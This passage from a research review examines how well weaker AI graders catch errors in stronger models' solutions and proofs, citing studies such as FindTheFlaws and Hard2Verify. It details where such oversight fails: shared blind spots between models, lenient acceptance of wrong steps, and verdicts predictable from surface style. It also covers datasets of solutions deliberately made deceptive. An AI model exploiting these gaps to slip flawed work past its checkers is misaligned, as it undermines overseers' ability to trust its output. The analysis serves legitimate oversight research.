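| Wrong share after filtering | 25% | 18% |

Filtering halves the weaker solver's error share but reduces the stronger solver's only from 20% to 18%. The stronger solver makes less than half as many errors, yet slightly more errors get past the grader. The grader would need to catch about 58% of the stronger solver's errors to halve its error share from 20% to 10%.

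The grader's rejections also become less informative. About 93% of them are justified for the weaker solver, compared with 46% for the stronger one, so more than half of the stronger solver's rejections are false alarms. These figures are only illustrative, because the solvers' accuracies are invented and the catch rates come from problems that every solver sometimes failed.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the improvement from filtering as "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's original accuracy. In the example, the gain is about 25 points for the weaker solver and 2 for the stronger one. The researchers tested how well verifier gain predicts real improvements by pairing 12 solvers with 12 graders and letting each solver try up to ten times, stopping when the grader accepted a solution. The prediction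 became more accurate as the number of attempts increased.

Zhou and colleagues' filtering results follow the same pattern. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the weaker Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Qwen3-4B already solved 93.8% of the same problems, and filtering raised its accuracy only to 95.4%. This still matched GPT-4o's own accuracy of 95.2%, and GPT-4o used fewer than half as many tokens to review a solution as to write one.

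### The same flaws with different graders

Zhou and colleagues' verdicts do not reveal whether a grader rejected a solution for the right reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, checked this by comparing graders' objections with experts' descriptions of the flaws. They assembled five datasets for research on scalable oversight:

- Adversarial MedQA has 319 medical exam questions with answers by a version of GPT-4, chosen so that about 80% of the answers are wrong. Clinicians described the faults, and the tests use the 222 questions with the more reliable labels.
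- Modified TheoremQA has 95 problems, mostly in mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution to each one, and the researchers reviewed and revised the results.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 graduate-level science questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, revised GPT-4's deceptive solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert, and marked the first error.
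- Python650 has 648 programming problems with a proposed program for each, along with arguments for and against its correctness. Programmers annotated the faults in the arguments.
- CELS has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. At least two experts reviewed every sentence.

The researchers gave five models the same flawed material. The table below shows how often four of them identified the flaw the experts had described. This had to be the first error for TheoremQA and GPQA, while the CELS scores are for individual sentences.

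| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 5.0% | 30.2% | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 48.4% | 52.2% | 64.2% | 74.7% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 31.4% | 41.0% | 65.4% | 61.8% |
| Python650 (arguments) | 32.9% | 44.7% | 60.6% | 59.9% |
| CELS: law | 34.7% | 53.6% | 81.9% | 45.9% |
| CELS: surgery | 44.9% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
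| CELS: Lojban | 35.0% | 52.5% | 62.4% | 71.5% |

The largest difference is on the medical questions, where o3-mini identified 66.2% of the flaws and Llama 5.0%. These are natural errors, and both models read the same answers. But the labels are uncertain because clinicians often disagreed about these questions. A single clinician from outside the original panel identified the same flaw as the panel only 34.4% of the time.

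Recchia and colleagues suggest using such pairs of models to test oversight methods. A stronger but imperfect model would do the work, a weaker model such as Llama would oversee it, and researchers would use the expert labels to check whether the overseer's judgements improved with help. The test needs flaws that the overseer misses on its own, and these datasets contain them.

The models' ranking also depends on the subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified far more flaws than o3-mini in the legal arguments but fewer in Lojban. The legal result rests on only 40 arguments, and the plausible range for o3-mini is 27% to 65%, but even the top of that range is below Claude's score. A model that is weaker overall may therefore be the better grader in some fields. A Claude model judged whether the graders' descriptions matched the experts', which could have favoured the Claude graders.

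When the weaker graders rejected a flawed solution, they were also less likely to have found its first error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, Llama rejected 68% of the flawed solutions and identified the first error in 31%, a little under half as many. o3-mini rejected 96% and identified the first error in 62%, about two-thirds as many. Comparing rejection rates alone would therefore make Llama look closer to o3-mini than it is.

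No grader could be expected to reach 100%, because even when the researchers showed a model the correct and flawed GPQA solutions side by side, with labels, its choice of first error matched the expert's only 74% of the time. The prompt's instruction to look for subtle errors also seems to have made the graders strict. On GPQA, o3-mini passed only 56% of the correct solutions and Llama 54%, far below the pass rates that Zhou and colleagues usually saw.

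### Shared blind spots

A grader may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Lu and colleagues studied this with 37 models, counting different generations of a model, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, as separate families. As models became better solvers, they accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family, including themselves, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Graders also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were similar in meaning to their own.

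Models that reason at length gained almost nothing from grading their own answers, probably because they had already checked them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In *Hard2Verify*, models judged the steps of their own proofs correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This result is less encouraging than it seems, because a grader that accepted every step would already match the solver's score.

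Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate may have fallen from 68% to 17% partly because it was grading a Llama model in the first case and another Qwen model in the second. But GPT-4o's catch rate also fell sharply as the solvers improved, so the shared model family cannot be the whole explanation.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. A second set of 349 models showed the same trend.

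Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. These judges overestimated weaker models' accuracy because they counted shared mistakes as correct. They also underestimated stronger models' accuracy, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong. A weak grader that only compares answers would therefore reject much of a stronger solver's best work. When the graders in Zhou and colleagues' study misjudged strong solvers, they mostly accepted wrong answers, perhaps because they also read the reasoning and found it convincing.

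Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. If the results match on 84% instead, the excess is 16 points out of a possible 32, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chooses and the probability it assigns to each option.

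They used it to study nine judges and found that all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although this may not carry over to grading.

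Repeated checks help an overseer less when the grader tends to miss the same errors each time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong solution its own probability of being accepted. If a grader accepts 83% of wrong solutions overall, and each has an independent 83% chance of passing each check, only about 16% will pass ten checks (0.83^10). But if the grader always accepts the same 83% and always rejects the rest, 83% will pass no matter how many checks it runs. Adding more graders helps only insofar as they miss different errors.

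A weaker grader may have one advantage. If models' errors become more alike as the models become more accurate, a weaker grader's mistakes should overlap less with a frontier solver's than another frontier model's would. But the weaker grader also knows less, and these studies do not show which effect is larger when the task is to find an error in written reasoning.

### From detection to location

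Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, so if it had named a step each time, it could have located at most 17% of the first errors. If it had named the right step in only half of those cases, roughly as Llama did on GPQA Diamond Plus, it would have located about 8%. This is a rough guess, because the GPQA errors were written to deceive and asking for a step number might change how thoroughly the grader checks each solution.

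A better solver will usually be better at locating the first error, but not always. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), a tutor built on GPT-4 correctly pointed out a counting mistake in step 5, but the solution had gone wrong before that step. Among the 20 graders of agent logs that Fan and colleagues tested, those that labelled steps more accurately also tended to find the first error more accurately (correlation 0.90). This does not show how either ability changes as the solver improves.

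No published study appears to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' 15-by-15 comparison and scored graders on whether they located the exact first wrong step. The models they tested are well behind today's best, so the catch rates are out of date and the trend needs testing on current solvers.

ProcessBench could provide a first answer, because Zheng and colleagues recorded which model wrote each solution. The larger solvers wrote 354 of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and the smaller ones 405. If graders locate around 30% of first errors, these samples are large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points between the two groups. The solvers did not all attempt the same problems, so a comparison would have to adjust for problem difficulty. It should also rank solvers by how many problems they solve rather than by size, since a small model trained for mathematics, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B,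 may be stronger than a general model ten times its size.

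## Graders tested on frontier models' proofs

*Hard2Verify*, which Salesforce researchers released in October 2025, resembles an overseer's position more closely than ProcessBench does. Its solutions are Olympiad proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of its 29 graders are weaker than GPT-5, the best of those three solvers. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' graders, they also had to identify the first wrong step.

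### Problems, proofs and labels

The 80 problems come from ten competitions, and nearly half are from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). All 80 became public in July 2024 or later, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. For 78.5% of the solutions, the problem is open-ended and usually requires a proof, so a grader cannot just compare final answers.

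Each solver wrote one solution per problem, without tools, and divided it into steps. The researchers removed garbled solutions and those that packed the argument into a few dense steps. That left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, or about nine each. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, and gave them the official solutions. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review.

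The annotators marked a step correct only if it was true and followed from the earlier steps. If a step used a theorem, they checked that the theorem's conditions held. If a step used "by a similar argument" to cover a second case, they checked that the argument carried over. Any step that relied on an earlier error counted as wrong. By this standard, 1,080 steps were correct and 780 were not. The solvers usually began well and went wrong after a few steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were flawless.

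The published rates imply that 42 solutions were flawless and 158 flawed. Each flawless solution therefore accounts for 2.4 percentage points of a grader's pass rate, so a difference of a few points may reflect only one or two proofs.

### Rejecting a proof and finding its error

The researchers used two prompts. With the direct prompt, they asked the grader for the number of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. With the step-by-step prompt, they asked for a verdict on every step and counted a solution as rejected if the grader marked any step wrong. They scored the graders' verdicts on whole solutions with the harmonic mean of the pass rate and the catch rate, and error location with the same F1 as ProcessBench.

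With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, scores almost as well as GPT-5 at judging whole solutions (83.3 against 89.5). It falls further behind at locating errors (57.8 against 75.7), so the gap grows from 6 points to 18. With the direct prompt, the location scores are 45.3 and 69.7, a gap of 24 points. About a third of the increase from 6 points to 24 therefore comes from the change of prompt.

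The table below uses only the step-by-step prompt. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Grader | Flawless solutions passed (of 42) | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First errors located (of 158) | Rejections that named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 38 | 122 | 67 | 55% |
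| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 91 | 27 | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41 | 26 | 6 | 23% |

Weaker graders reject fewer of the flawed proofs, and when they do reject one, they are less likely to have found the first error. Qwen3-8B, a small model, rejected more than half of the flawed proofs, but an overseer who checked the step it flagged would find the first error there less than a third of the time.

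Graders that did reasonably well on ProcessBench scored much lower on these proofs with the same direct prompt. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it located the first error in only 2 of 158 flawed proofs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 61.2 to 16.4, and the trained step grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The rates for the Qwen step graders are consistent with a set of only 100 solutions, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. The stronger solvers may have contributed to these drops, but the problems are also harder than most in ProcessBench and the labelling standard is stricter.

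### Accepting almost everything

Weak graders mostly failed by accepting wrong steps. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-32B accepted 92% and rejected 36%, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% and rejected 14%, and Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% and rejected 10%. Llama would look nearly perfect if tested only on sound proofs. The researchers observe that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems. They suggest that a grader may need some minimum of that ability to catch errors at all.

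Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, wrongly accepted two proofs that illustrate these errors. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two polynomials to be identical but showed only that they agree at one point. Different polynomials can agree at a point, as x² and x do at x = 1. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number α into a whole part m and a remainder β, but treated only the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. It left out the case where m is even and β is below 1/3. Neither step contains an arithmetic mistake or a contradiction.

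The prompts may have contributed to this leniency. The annotators had instructions to reject unfounded leaps, misapplied theorems and missing cases, while the graders' prompts mentioned only mathematical errors, logical inconsistencies and reliance on earlier errors. A grader following those prompts could reasonably accept a true but unproved claim. The researchers could test this by giving the graders the annotators' guidelines, which might show that some of the missed errors came from a difference in standards.

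Some weak graders were strict rather than lenient. With the direct prompt, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed only 18 of the 42 flawless proofs and located only 16 of the 158 first errors. Skywork-PRM-7B, a trained step grader, rejected about 96% of the flawed proofs it scored, but also about 82% of the flawless ones, so its high catch rate came from rejecting nearly everything. It located the first error in about 5% of the flawed proofs.

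### What a guess would score

*Hard2Verify* compares graders with a "random guess" that is right half the time on flawed solutions and half the time on flawless ones, for an F1 of 50. This baseline makes sense for accepting or rejecting a whole solution, but not for choosing among its steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score of 37.3 for locating the first wrong step, though far below 50, is therefore not necessarily worse than chance.

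A solution with n steps allows n + 1 answers, counting "no error". A random guess is right 1/(n + 1) of the time, whether or not the solution is flawed. With nine or so steps, that gives an F1 of about 10.

A cleverer guesser could say "no error" with some probability q and otherwise pick a step at random. It would pass a share q of the flawless solutions and locate (1 − q)/n of the first errors, so

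F1 = 2q(1 − q) / (1 + (n − 1)q)

This is highest when q = 1/(1 + √n). For nine steps, that is about 25%, which gives an F1 of about 12. Errors are more common at some steps than others, so a guesser that knew the usual positions would do better. If it found 20% of first errors by position, as simple rules do on parts of ProcessBench, its best F1 would be about 19.

Chance on this test is therefore between 10 and 20. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, Qwen3-8B (34.3) and gpt-oss-20B (45.3) all score well above that, so they have some ability to locate errors in stronger models' proofs, though they are wrong most of the time. The scores of Qwen2.5-7B (16.0) and Qwen2.5-72B (16.4) could come from well-informed guessing. Llama scores 2.5, below blind guessing, because it hardly ever names a step.

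### Whose errors were hardest to catch

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own proofs and one another's. All three found wrong steps easiest to catch in the proofs by Claude, the weakest solver, which agrees with the trend Zhou and colleagues found. GPT-5 and Gemini both found them hardest to catch in Gemini's proofs, even though GPT-5 was the best solver and wrote more flawless proofs than Gemini.

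Unlike the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, this one was not limited to problems that every solver had failed, so some of Claude's errors are presumably on easier problems that the other two solved. These catch rates also count individual steps, and every step that depends on an error is wrong too. An early error can therefore produce many wrong steps, and a grader that notices it can correctly mark them all as wrong. Comparing how often each grader located the first error in each solver's proofs would avoid this problem.

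The graders also differed in how they treated correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Zhou and colleagues had mostly found the opposite, with graders accepting more of the strongest solvers' correct work. With only three solvers, it is hard to tell whether Gemini rejected more of GPT-5's correct steps because GPT-5 is stronger or because of how it writes proofs.

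### Labelling every step first

Asking for a verdict on every step raised 12 of the 23 graders' F1 scores for locating the first error and lowered the other 11. The researchers suggest that this prompt makes a grader inspect each step more closely, and that only the more capable graders benefit. The counts behind the scores point to another explanation for much of the change.

| Grader | Flawless passed, direct → step by step | First errors located, direct → step by step | Location F1 |
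|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 | 45.2 → 33.6 |

Gemini gained ten points because it rejected fewer sound proofs, but it located no more errors than before. The same is largely true of gpt-oss-20B. Seed-OSS-36B also became more lenient, but it already passed most sound proofs, so it had little to gain, and it located a third fewer errors. Only GPT-5 clearly improved at both locating errors and passing sound proofs. Asking for "the first incorrect step" may suggest to a model that there is one, even though the prompt allows the answer −1, while asking for separate verdicts does not. So the better prompt for a weak overseer probably depends on whether it tends to reject too many proofs or too few.

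### Longer thinking and majority votes

More reasoning before the verdict improved every grader the researchers tried it on, as measured by scores for labelling individual steps, not for locating the first wrong step. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9, gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 from about 76 to 85.8. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B came within about six points of GPT-5 at low effort.

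Majority voting barely changed the score when the researchers drew 32 sets of verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at low effort and took votes over samples of 4 to 16. Their explanation is that a proof has to be checked step by step, so spending time on each step helps more than several hurried readings.

Leniency is a simpler explanation. If a grader notices a certain wrong step in 30% of its attempts, a majority vote over 15 attempts will reject that step only about 5% of the time. Voting corrects mistakes that a grader makes occasionally, but it makes the grader's usual mistakes even more frequent. This would also explain why voting barely helped Qwen3-8B locate errors in these proofs. An overseer could instead check any step that a few of the attempts reject, but would then face more false alarms.

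### Do models check better than they solve?

The researchers also compared how well each solver wrote proofs with how well it checked them. For each solution, they measured the share of steps that were correct (the solve rate) and the share that the same model labelled correctly as a grader (the verification rate). The verification rate was almost always higher. This gives them "some optimism" that graders may not need to be as powerful as the solvers they check.

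The comparison has the built-in floor mentioned earlier, since a grader that accepts every step already matches the solve rate. Let s be the solve rate, p the share of correct steps that the grader accepts and c the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Then

verification rate = s × p + (1 − s) × c

and this exceeds s whenever the grader's justified rejections outnumber its false alarms. Almost any grader that is slow to reject will meet that condition.

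A grader can label a larger share of steps correctly than the solvers got right and still miss most of the errors. Over the whole benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 1,063 of the 1,080 correct steps but rejected only 79 of the 780 wrong ones. It therefore labelled 61.4% of the steps correctly, while the three frontier models that wrote the proofs got 58.1% of them right.

The strict labelling further skews the comparison in favour of grading, because one early error sharply lowers the solve rate and gives a grader that spots it credit for every dependent step. Each model graded only itself, so there was no capability gap and the result can't show how weak a grader could be. The location counts are better evidence on that point, and they favour strong graders.

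### Cues that replace checking

In other collections of graded proofs, the verdicts can be partly predicted without checking the mathematics, a weakness that affects error detection more than error location. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) examined several of these collections, including the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), which has about 3,000 training proofs and 292 test proofs with human verdicts. They wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if its text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-8B.

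It works because the solvers often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, put lines of hyphens between sections. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text scored 75.3%, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4. With a majority vote over eight attempts, gpt-oss-120B scored 87.7%. Human graders are right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so the corpus leaves little room to measure strong graders.

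Hard2Verify has a similar imbalance. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 68 of the 158 flawed proofs and only 4 of the 42 flawless ones. A grader that recognised Claude's style and rejected every proof written in it would catch 43% of the flawed proofs and pass 90% of the flawless ones. That would give it an F1 of 58 on whole solutions, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 33.6 and the much larger open model Kimi K2 at 51.7. Recognising the style would not help it find the wrong step, so location scores are harder to inflate this way.

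To distinguish checking the reasoning from responding to its style, Mahdavi and colleagues added a test in which the grader was weaker than the solvers. They took 19 hard competition problems with numerical answers and collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each from gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B. The grader was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-235B. They measured its precision, the share of accepted solutions that have the right answer, which would be 50% with random guessing.

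With a prompt adapted from ProcessBench, the grader accepted 74.9% of the solutions with right answers, and its precision was 58.2%. A much stricter prompt raised the precision only to 64.9% and lowered the share of right-answer solutions it accepted to 15.5%. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since a right answer can rest on a flawed step. But more than a third of the solutions the strict grader accepted had wrong answers, so the stricter prompt had not made it good at distinguishing solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.

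Training produced much the same pattern. The researchers trained the grader on the OPC proofs with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human verdicts. On a separate set of 204 competition proofs, its precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0%, and it still accepted 94.6% of the correct ones. On the numerical problems, its precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, and the share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The researchers suspect that it had learned to penalise missing justifications and to be more cautious in general, without getting better at judging the mathematics. A trained grader's improvement on proofs like those it was trained on may therefore not carry over to detecting errors in substance.

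### Checking research mathematics in 2026

All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and mathematicians have since begun to use newer models to check research papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a paper he had co-written in 2023, whose last section he had long doubted. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol located the error in the proof of Theorem 17, which misdescribed the kernels of certain maps.

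An overseer would want to use a grader this way, because the model named a place and the mathematician had only that place to check. All five reports were correct, which suggests few false alarms, but with so few reports the true share of correct ones could be as low as about half. The reports don't show how many errors the AI missed, because nobody knows how many remain in the papers it passed. The solvers were also human, so the results don't bear directly on a model that is stronger than its grader.

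A larger survey has the same limitation. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, discusses AI checks of preprints in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Among 656 papers from before August 2026, the checks found counterexamples that would require reworking a central claim in 5.95%, and errors with a simple repair in 30.49%. Among 137 papers from August and September, the figures were 1.46% and 16.06%. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which could explain the fall. If so, authors are removing the errors that models can find, so a second model would find fewer. The number of errors that no current model can find may not have changed.

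OpenAI's October 2026 release posed the harder problem of checking a very strong solver. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Once someone pointed out the error, OpenAI withdrew all three without further debate.

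It is unclear who located the error, or how. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 other manuscripts, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians. An outside reader, an employee or a model may have found the sign error, so the episode can't count as a success for weaker graders or for human ones.

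The withdrawn manuscripts could still provide a test, because they contain a natural error by a solver stronger than the public models of the time, and the error's position is now known. Researchers could give the manuscripts to weaker models, without OpenAI's explanation, and see which ones locate the error. The three papers share one error, so they would make only one test item, but some of the 14 revised manuscripts might supply more. Models trained after October 2026 would have to be left out because their training data may include the explanations.

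The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because few people could have read many of the papers in so short a time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the collection has a complete, computer-checked proof in Lean. A sign error that breaks an argument could not survive in such a proof. A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed this for the collection. For the other 58%, a person or a model has to read the argument.

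## Ways to make a stronger model's work checkable by a weaker one

An overseer who can't get a better grader can still change what the grader reads and how many times, or ask the solver for work that is easier to check. Most of these methods have brought modest gains. Formal proof helps much more because a simple program can check every step, but someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

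### Splitting a proof into modules

In a formal proof, each lemma states what it assumes and what it concludes, so a checker can take the lemmas one at a time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to ordinary mathematical prose. It divides a proof into modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument from one to the other. It also records which modules use which conclusions, to rule out circular arguments.

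The procedure needs no training and uses the same general model at every stage:

1. The model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen anything. It then compares each module with the original and rewrites any that don't match.
2. It checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and argument, along with the statements of any other modules the argument uses, which it takes as proved.
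3. It reviews all the objections together, drops those that are trivial or that the translation introduced, and matches the rest to steps of the original solution. The researchers call this calibration.
4. It repeats the process up to eight times, and a step counts as wrong if any run flags it.

A flawed solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem shows how this can help. An early lemma proved that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as proof of the stronger claim that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The module check put the early lemma's statement next to the argument that misused it, and the grader rejected the later lemma.

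Barkallah and colleagues tested the procedure on Hard2Verify's frontier-model proofs, with GPT-5.4 mini as the grader, and compared it with a direct reading of the whole solution. With eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but splitting the proof produced fewer false flags. That 90% includes steps that merely inherit an earlier error, so it does not show how often the grader found the first wrong step.

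The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

| Change | Result on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| Skip the comparison of the translation with the original | Slightly worse, at roughly a quarter less cost |
| Read the translated proof as a whole instead of by module | Worse than the full procedure, better than reading the original directly |
| Keep every objection instead of reviewing them | Worse than reading the original directly |
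| Check each original step separately, with the whole solution in view | Higher precision, but six runs to match the recall of one direct reading |
| Check each original step without the rest of the solution | Worse than the previous version on both measures |

Checking modules worked much better than checking the original steps, even though both take about the same number of calls (solutions average 9.9 modules and 9.3 original steps). Extra checking alone therefore does not explain the gain. Reviewing the objections was essential, which fits the earlier point that false alarms add up when a grader makes many separate judgements.

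Barkallah and colleagues also prove that each check need not get longer as the proof does. If no part of a module is longer than L characters and assumptions nest at most D levels deep, each check needs an input of at most a constant times L(L + D + 1). A proof with 200 modules then needs more checks than one with 20, but not longer ones. This helps a grader that loses track of long arguments, but it does not make any single inference easier, so a grader that cannot follow the hardest module will still fail there.

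GPT-5.4 mini probably wasn't weaker than the solvers it checked. It dates from March 2026, five months after Hard2Verify's release, though its name suggests a small model. Its recall of roughly 90% came from pooling eight direct readings, so it isn't comparable with the 79% of wrong steps that GPT-5, the best of the solvers, rejected in a single reading. It is still far above the 10% that Llama-3.3-70B managed. A fairer test of weak oversight would use a grader like Llama and first measure how many of the 80 problems it can solve. Such a grader might also struggle with the translation, since dividing a proof into modules requires some understanding of how the proof works.

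The gains were larger on research papers. The researchers collected preprints whose authors had later acknowledged an error in a specific lemma or theorem, and asked GPT-5.4 mini to find it. Splitting the proofs raised recall and reduced false flags. After eight runs, both methods still missed about half of the known errors and flagged several other places in each paper. Some of those flags may be correct, because authors disclose only the errors they know about.

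A third test used 16 AI-written proofs for problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research. Referees had found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs, and the grader, GPT-5.5, had to locate each error and correctly explain it. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without, a difference of about three errors, at almost the same precision (77% and 76%). GPT-5.5 also decided whether each objection matched the referees', so it may have repeated some of its grading mistakes in the scoring.

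### Requiring the grader to justify every step

A grader can also treat a step as unproved until the grader has written it out more fully. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) has the grader list what each step relies on and label each item as a fact from the proof itself, a result from the literature or routine background. For every outside result, the grader must give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the result applies.

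Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the fuller derivation is complete, and "flawed" only when the grader identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, which it must then confirm on a second look. The grader accepts the proof only if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof when it confirms a flaw or after five straight attempts without progress.

Sun tested this on 21 First Proof solutions, 10 of them flawed, using versions of GPT-5.4 with extensive reasoning. A flawed proof counted as correctly graded only if the grader also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three trials.

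| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level verification | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method only tied with the sentence-by-sentence grader, but it made a different kind of mistake. It caught a flawed proof by the research agent Aletheia that all three simpler methods had accepted, but it rejected one more sound proof than the sentence-by-sentence grader did.

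The three sound proofs that the grader did not accept relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described only as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, which cannot be inverted. Experts know that these matrices normally have positive diagonals, but the grader did not assume it. The third proof assumed that a certain group was linear, and the grader accepted the proof once Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

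With only 21 proofs, a difference of one or two is weak evidence that one method is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps, perhaps because it had seen public discussion of the problems. The proofs also came from solvers of different strengths, and Sun did not compare their ability with the grader's.

Rejecting a proof after repeated failures helps a weak overseer because an argument too hard to follow no longer passes by default. However, a stronger solver will write more steps that are sound but that the grader cannot expand. If the capability gap is wide enough, the grader would reject almost everything.

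### Rejecting a solution if any run objects

Barkallah and colleagues' rule of accepting any run's objection keeps the occasional catches that a majority vote discards, along with every occasional false alarm.

Suppose a grader rejects 40% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones in a single run. If a solution is rejected whenever any of eight independent runs rejects it, the grader will reject 98% of flawed solutions (1 − 0.6^8) but also 57% of sound ones (1 − 0.9^8). An overseer might accept losing that many sound solutions when an undetected error would be very harmful and the solver can easily produce another solution.

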